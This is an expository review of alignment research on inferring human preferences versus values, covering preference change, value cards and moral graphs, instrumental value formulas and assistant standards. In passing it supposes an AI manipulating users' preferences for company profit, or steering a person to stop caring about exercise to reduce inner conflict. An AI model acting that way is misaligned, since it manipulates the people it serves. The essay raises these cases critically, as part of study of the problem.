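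A friend in the assistant's position might remind Alice of her rule, ask whether she still means it, and then let her order the burger. If she had asked the friend to hold her to the rule because she always gives in at night, the friend might wait until morning before acting on her new choice. These judgements depend on why she changed her mind, how serious the consequences are and whether she can reverse her decision. The friend can make them without adding up the satisfaction of every possible version of Alice.

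The comparison with friends is less reassuring when a company owns the assistant. A friend rarely profits from making Alice want to spend more time with them. A popular assistant can also repeat a mistake with millions of people, while a friend's bad judgement affects only a few. Carroll and colleagues note that economic pressures often conflict with users' wellbeing, so companies have a reason to call profitable influence acceptable. Developers can reduce the risk by asking people in advance about major changes and testing how users' preferences change over months before deciding that a system's influence is harmless.

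## Are preferences the right thing to infer?

All eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compared rely on the preferences of some version of the person. A more radical view is that an AI should serve whatever underlies those preferences, such as the person's values or reasons. Similarly, a doctor treats a request for painkillers as a clue to what is wrong.

Most alignment research does not separate preferences from values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79 per cent of the papers neither defined nor described values, and 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for them. But they drew their sample from papers that cite four well-known ones, three of which are about training AI on human feedback, so preferences were bound to be common. They also report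 that 53 per cent treated values as static, but this figure is unreliable because two people reading the same paper agreed on this question only about half the time.

### The reasons behind a ranking

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case against relying on preferences. It argues that people construct their preferences from values and reasons. A preference is therefore good evidence of what someone cares about, but an AI should not treat satisfying it as the final aim.

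Suppose Ana prefers shift B because her father is ill and eats properly only when she cooks for him. An assistant given only her ranking will keep looking for shifts that leave her evenings free. If it is also given the reason, it can suggest a meal delivery service as well, and it will predict that she will return to shift A when her father recovers.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe decisions in three steps. People first judge the options on each value separately, then weigh the values against one another as far as they can, and then choose. A weighted sum with fixed weights is one way to do the second step, but people may weigh the same values differently in different situations. Sometimes they can't weigh them at all. Someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom might find that neither is better,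 and then there is no complete ranking to infer. The first step can be complicated too. Helpfulness is much harder to score than pay, because judging whether an action was helpful requires working out what the person being helped was trying to do.

According to the paper, a single reward function is good enough for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade price against quality. Its argument is mainly about general assistants that help someone with many parts of life over several years. Some of that person's preferences will change because they learn new facts or think harder, and the assistant could then aim for what they would want if they were better informed. But if Ana comes to care more about family after having a child, her new preferences are not necessarily better informed than her old ones, and the assistant again has to decide which to act on.

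Looking for reasons makes the inference harder in one respect, because an observer now has to work out from the same record of shifts what Ana values, how she weighed those values on each occasion and how she turned the result into a choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that decisions alone may not reveal this much. They suggest drawing on what language models have learned about the meaning of words like "helpful", and assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and mental effort. This assumption rules out Armstrong and Mindermann's perverse explanation, in which Ana wants as little pay as possible and chooses as badly as possible, but it doesn't show whether she took shift B to cook for her father or because the bus is quieter.

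### Inferring one value from another

People also care about many things that their behaviour never reveals. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example that he would hate to find a scorpion in his bedroom but has never had occasion to show it. Such preferences can sometimes be inferred from other people's behaviour, as when a music service uses the tastes of similar listeners to guess which unfamiliar bands someone will like. That method fails for events that have never happened to anyone, such as a new kind of catastrophe.

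He argues that we can fill many of these gaps because people value some things as a means to others. We can be confident that a complete stranger doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, since nearly everyone wants to avoid injury. His formula for the value of an outcome o, slightly rearranged, is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)]

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake, and the sum covers every other outcome x that o might affect. The first bracket is how much better x is than its absence, and the second is how much more likely the person thinks o makes x.

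De Font-Reaulx applies this to Miriam, who is deciding whether to have a flu vaccine. Suppose staying free of flu is worth 50 points to her, a sore arm is worth −1, and she believes the vaccine would raise her chance of avoiding flu from 90 to 96 per cent. Being vaccinated is then worth −1 + 50 × 0.06 = 2 points, so she has the vaccine. If she learned that she was already immune, it would be worth −1 and she would not have it. An observer who knows what she thinks about flu and vaccines can predict both decisions without having seen her make a similar one.

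According to de Font-Reaulx, IRL would wrongly conclude from Miriam's visit to the clinic that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. This is a real danger, but IRL can avoid it in principle, because an MDP accounts for the consequences of actions. A program whose model includes catching flu can attach the reward to staying well instead. However, her visit fits both explanations, as Ana's Friday shifts did.

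Inferring an end from a means also requires knowing what the person believes. If Miriam thinks the vaccine improves her chances by 6 percentage points, her visit shows that avoiding flu is worth more than about 17 points to her. If she thinks it improves them by only 2 points, avoiding flu must be worth more than 50. She may also have gone because her employer insisted.

The method works best when a person's basic values all favour the same answer. A global catastrophe would be bad for Ana's health, her family and her income, so we can predict that she would oppose it without knowing how she weighs them. Prediction is harder when her values conflict. Suppose that a new robot could care for her father, which would add 2 points to her pay score and take 2 points from family time. If w is her weight on pay, the change is worth 2w − 2(1 − w) = 4w − 2 to her, so she would welcome the robot if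 w is above 0.5 and reject it if w is below 0.5. We can tell what she will consider from how her values are connected, but we still need the weight to predict her answer.

The method is also little help with values that don't derive from anything else. De Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume, who observed that a man may exercise for his health and want health because sickness is painful, but can give no further reason for hating pain. The formula allows for such values through r(o), but it can't predict them. If someone wants tigers to survive for their own sake, we couldn't infer that from the person's attitudes to money and health. Other values may persist after the reason for them is gone, as when someone who learned to save in poverty keeps hoarding after becoming rich.

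De Font-Reaulx concludes that human values are not irreducibly complex, but his examples support only the weaker claim that many values can be predicted from more basic ones. He also relies on the claim that the brain calculates expected value in a common currency. He calls the evidence for this overwhelming, but Hayden and Niv dispute it. He leaves open what an AI should do for someone who smokes only because they falsely believe smoking is harmless.

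### Asking people for their reasons

A more direct way to learn someone's reasons is to ask. For *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had a chatbot based on GPT-4 interview 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three difficult requests and said what an AI should consider when answering it. The requests came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son refused to do his homework, and someone asking what weapons the rioters carried at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

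The researchers define a value by what a person pays attention to when making a choice, leaving out purely practical concerns. When someone picks a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, whether it is open is a practical concern, but whether it is quiet enough for a close conversation may reflect a value. If a participant began with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", the researchers' chatbot asked what they had paid attention to in meaningful choices they had made, then summarised the answers on a "values card". These cards can distinguish values that share a name. Of three people who value honesty, one may pay attention to the strength of the evidence, another to how a listener might misunderstand, and a third to whether the words feel true to who they are.

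To combine the cards, the researchers had GPT-4 write stories in which a fictional person moved from one value to another. Each participant read three and said whether the person had become wiser. When most agreed that the person had, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. They ranked the values with PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, which gives more weight to an arrow if it comes from a value that others point to.

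About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. The ranking also seemed to reflect relevant experience. Among people who mentioned having had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "informed autonomy". This value rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes.

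The graph had only one small loop, in which the arrows led from a value back to itself. GPT-4 may have produced some of this apparently impressive agreement on divisive subjects. It generated both the value each story would end on and a story that made the change seem wise, so a consistent bias in its output could prevent loops. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Showing half of the participants the same pairs of values in reverse would test this.

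Participants also endorsed cards written for other requests as often as cards written for their own, at about 38 per cent in each case. The researchers take this as a sign that the values carry over to new situations, but it could also mean that some cards are so agreeable that they seem to suit almost anything.

An interview can reveal a reason that no record of choices would contain, such as Ana's father's illness. But people may misjudge their own motives or give the reason that sounds best, so their answers still need interpreting. The survey showed that people recognised themselves in their cards, but not that the cards predict what they do. The study also did not include training a chatbot on the graph.

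All three researchers later contributed to *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a broader family of "thick models of value". These would restrict what can count as a value, much as grammar restricts what can count as a sentence, and leave people free to hold the values they choose. The aim is to separate lasting values from addictions, fads and social pressure. A preference ranking can't do this, because someone who puts career before relationships has the same ranking whether the cause is ambition or pressure from others. The paper describes the approach as "still mostly theoretical".

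### Preferences made by asking

Asking people what they want can also change the answer. *Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that people often form preferences while answering, instead of recalling them. They favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even if the numbers are equivalent. Their preferences can also depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. After a difficult choice, people often come to like the chosen option more, especially if they had no firm preference before. An assistant that asks Ana to choose between two unfamiliar rotas may therefore help create the preference it then records.

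The paper concludes that developers should govern the process by which preferences form. As well as the caps on influence described earlier, it proposes four requirements:

| Requirement | What the AI should do |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Keep conflict between the person's urges, goals, commitments and values within a set limit |
| Reflective endorsement | Act so that the person, looking back at the end, approves of how things went |
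| Epistemic integrity | Avoid adding to the factual errors on which the person's preferences rest |
| Empowerment | Keep the person's options open when it is unsure what they want |

Some of these requirements could give bad results if used alone. If Diana wants to exercise but keeps scrolling on her phone, an AI could reduce her inner conflict by getting her to stop caring about exercise. Bob, once converted to conspiracy theories, would approve of the change. The caps on influence and the rule about factual errors should help in both cases, so the proposal depends on combining the requirements.

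They also depend on measurement. The paper describes a person's preferences and beliefs as hidden states that the system must infer from behaviour, feedback and language. To enforce a cap on preference change, a developer would have to distinguish real change from noise, which was difficult even in repeated surveys designed for the purpose. The paper's distinction between what an AI does and how designers let it present options is useful because a company could, for example, stop videos from playing automatically without first inferring anyone's preferences.

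### Standards for an assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think AI systems should follow standards suited to their role. Companies already train chatbots this way to some extent. When annotators compare two chatbot answers, they usually judge which is more helpful or truthful. An annotator who finds cricket boring can still recognise an accurate answer about it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that chatbots learn a standard for good answers from these judgements, even though developers call the judgements preferences.

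Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a good assistant admits that it may not know what someone wants, and doesn't pretend that one option is better when two are incomparable. It can put a person's values ahead of a passing request but leaves hard choices to them. It lets their values develop without manipulating the person, and refuses to help them harm others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the people affected should negotiate the standards for each kind of system. They prefer this to a single AI that maximises everyone's combined preferences, partly because people's preferences may have no common scale and partly because such a system would concentrate enormous power.

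Standards that suit people may not suit machines. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) cites studies in which people sometimes judged humans and AI systems differently. Klingefjord and colleagues see a similar limitation in their own method, which asks people what values they would use themselves. The ideal behaviour for an AI in therapy, for example, may differ from a human therapist's.

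The main advantage of a written standard is that nobody has to infer it from behaviour. People can read it, object to it and change it. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the rules people would agree to when they can't agree on a standard, and someone has to infer those rules. Applying a standard also requires knowing the individual. An assistant told to put Alice's values ahead of her passing requests still has to work out whether her order for fast food is a lapse or a change of mind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant must learn each user's preferences as well as the standards for helping.

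### The case for preferences

One good reason to keep using preferences is that researchers can test claims about them. If a model predicts that Ana will take shift A 69 per cent of the time, her next hundred choices can show that it is wrong. It is much harder to disprove a summary of her deepest values, especially one she finds appealing.

Relying on people's preferences also protects them from others who claim to know better. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues against aligning AI with people's combined preferences, on the grounds that even coherent and legitimate preferences often drive societies towards dysfunction. This may be true of some preferences, but somebody has to decide which ones count as flaws. A company could call Ana's wish to work fewer hours a flaw and her wish to earn more an aspiration. If an assistant defers to her choice unless there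 is strong evidence of a mistake, anyone who wants to overrule her has to provide that evidence.

Stuart Russell, who helped develop the first IRL algorithms, proposes that machines should aim to satisfy human preferences but start out uncertain about what those preferences are. Suppose an assistant thinks Ana's weight on pay is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.3. Whichever shift it books, the expected score is 2. If it asks her first, it can book the right one and score 2.4, so asking is worth up to 0.4 points. An assistant that was 90 per cent sure of 0.7 would expect 2.32 from booking shift A and would gain only 0.08 by asking. If it were certain, it would have no reason to ask. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that this uncertainty may remove some of the dangerous incentives of a system that maximises a single objective.

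Uncertainty helps only with possibilities that are in the assistant's model, though. If the model includes pay and family time but not the father's illness, the assistant can be appropriately uncertain about the weights and still miss why Ana wants her evenings free.

Edelman and colleagues add that nobody can learn preferences without some theory of value, because there are infinitely many comparisons to ask about. To find out whether someone cares about integrity, a researcher has to think of asking whether they would keep a promise under pressure. The researcher does need a theory to choose the questions, but can start with a guess and use the answers to correct it. If Ana says in an interview that she takes shift B to cook for her father, the assistant can check what she chooses in a month when he is away. If she still takes shift B, cooking for him was at most part of the reason.
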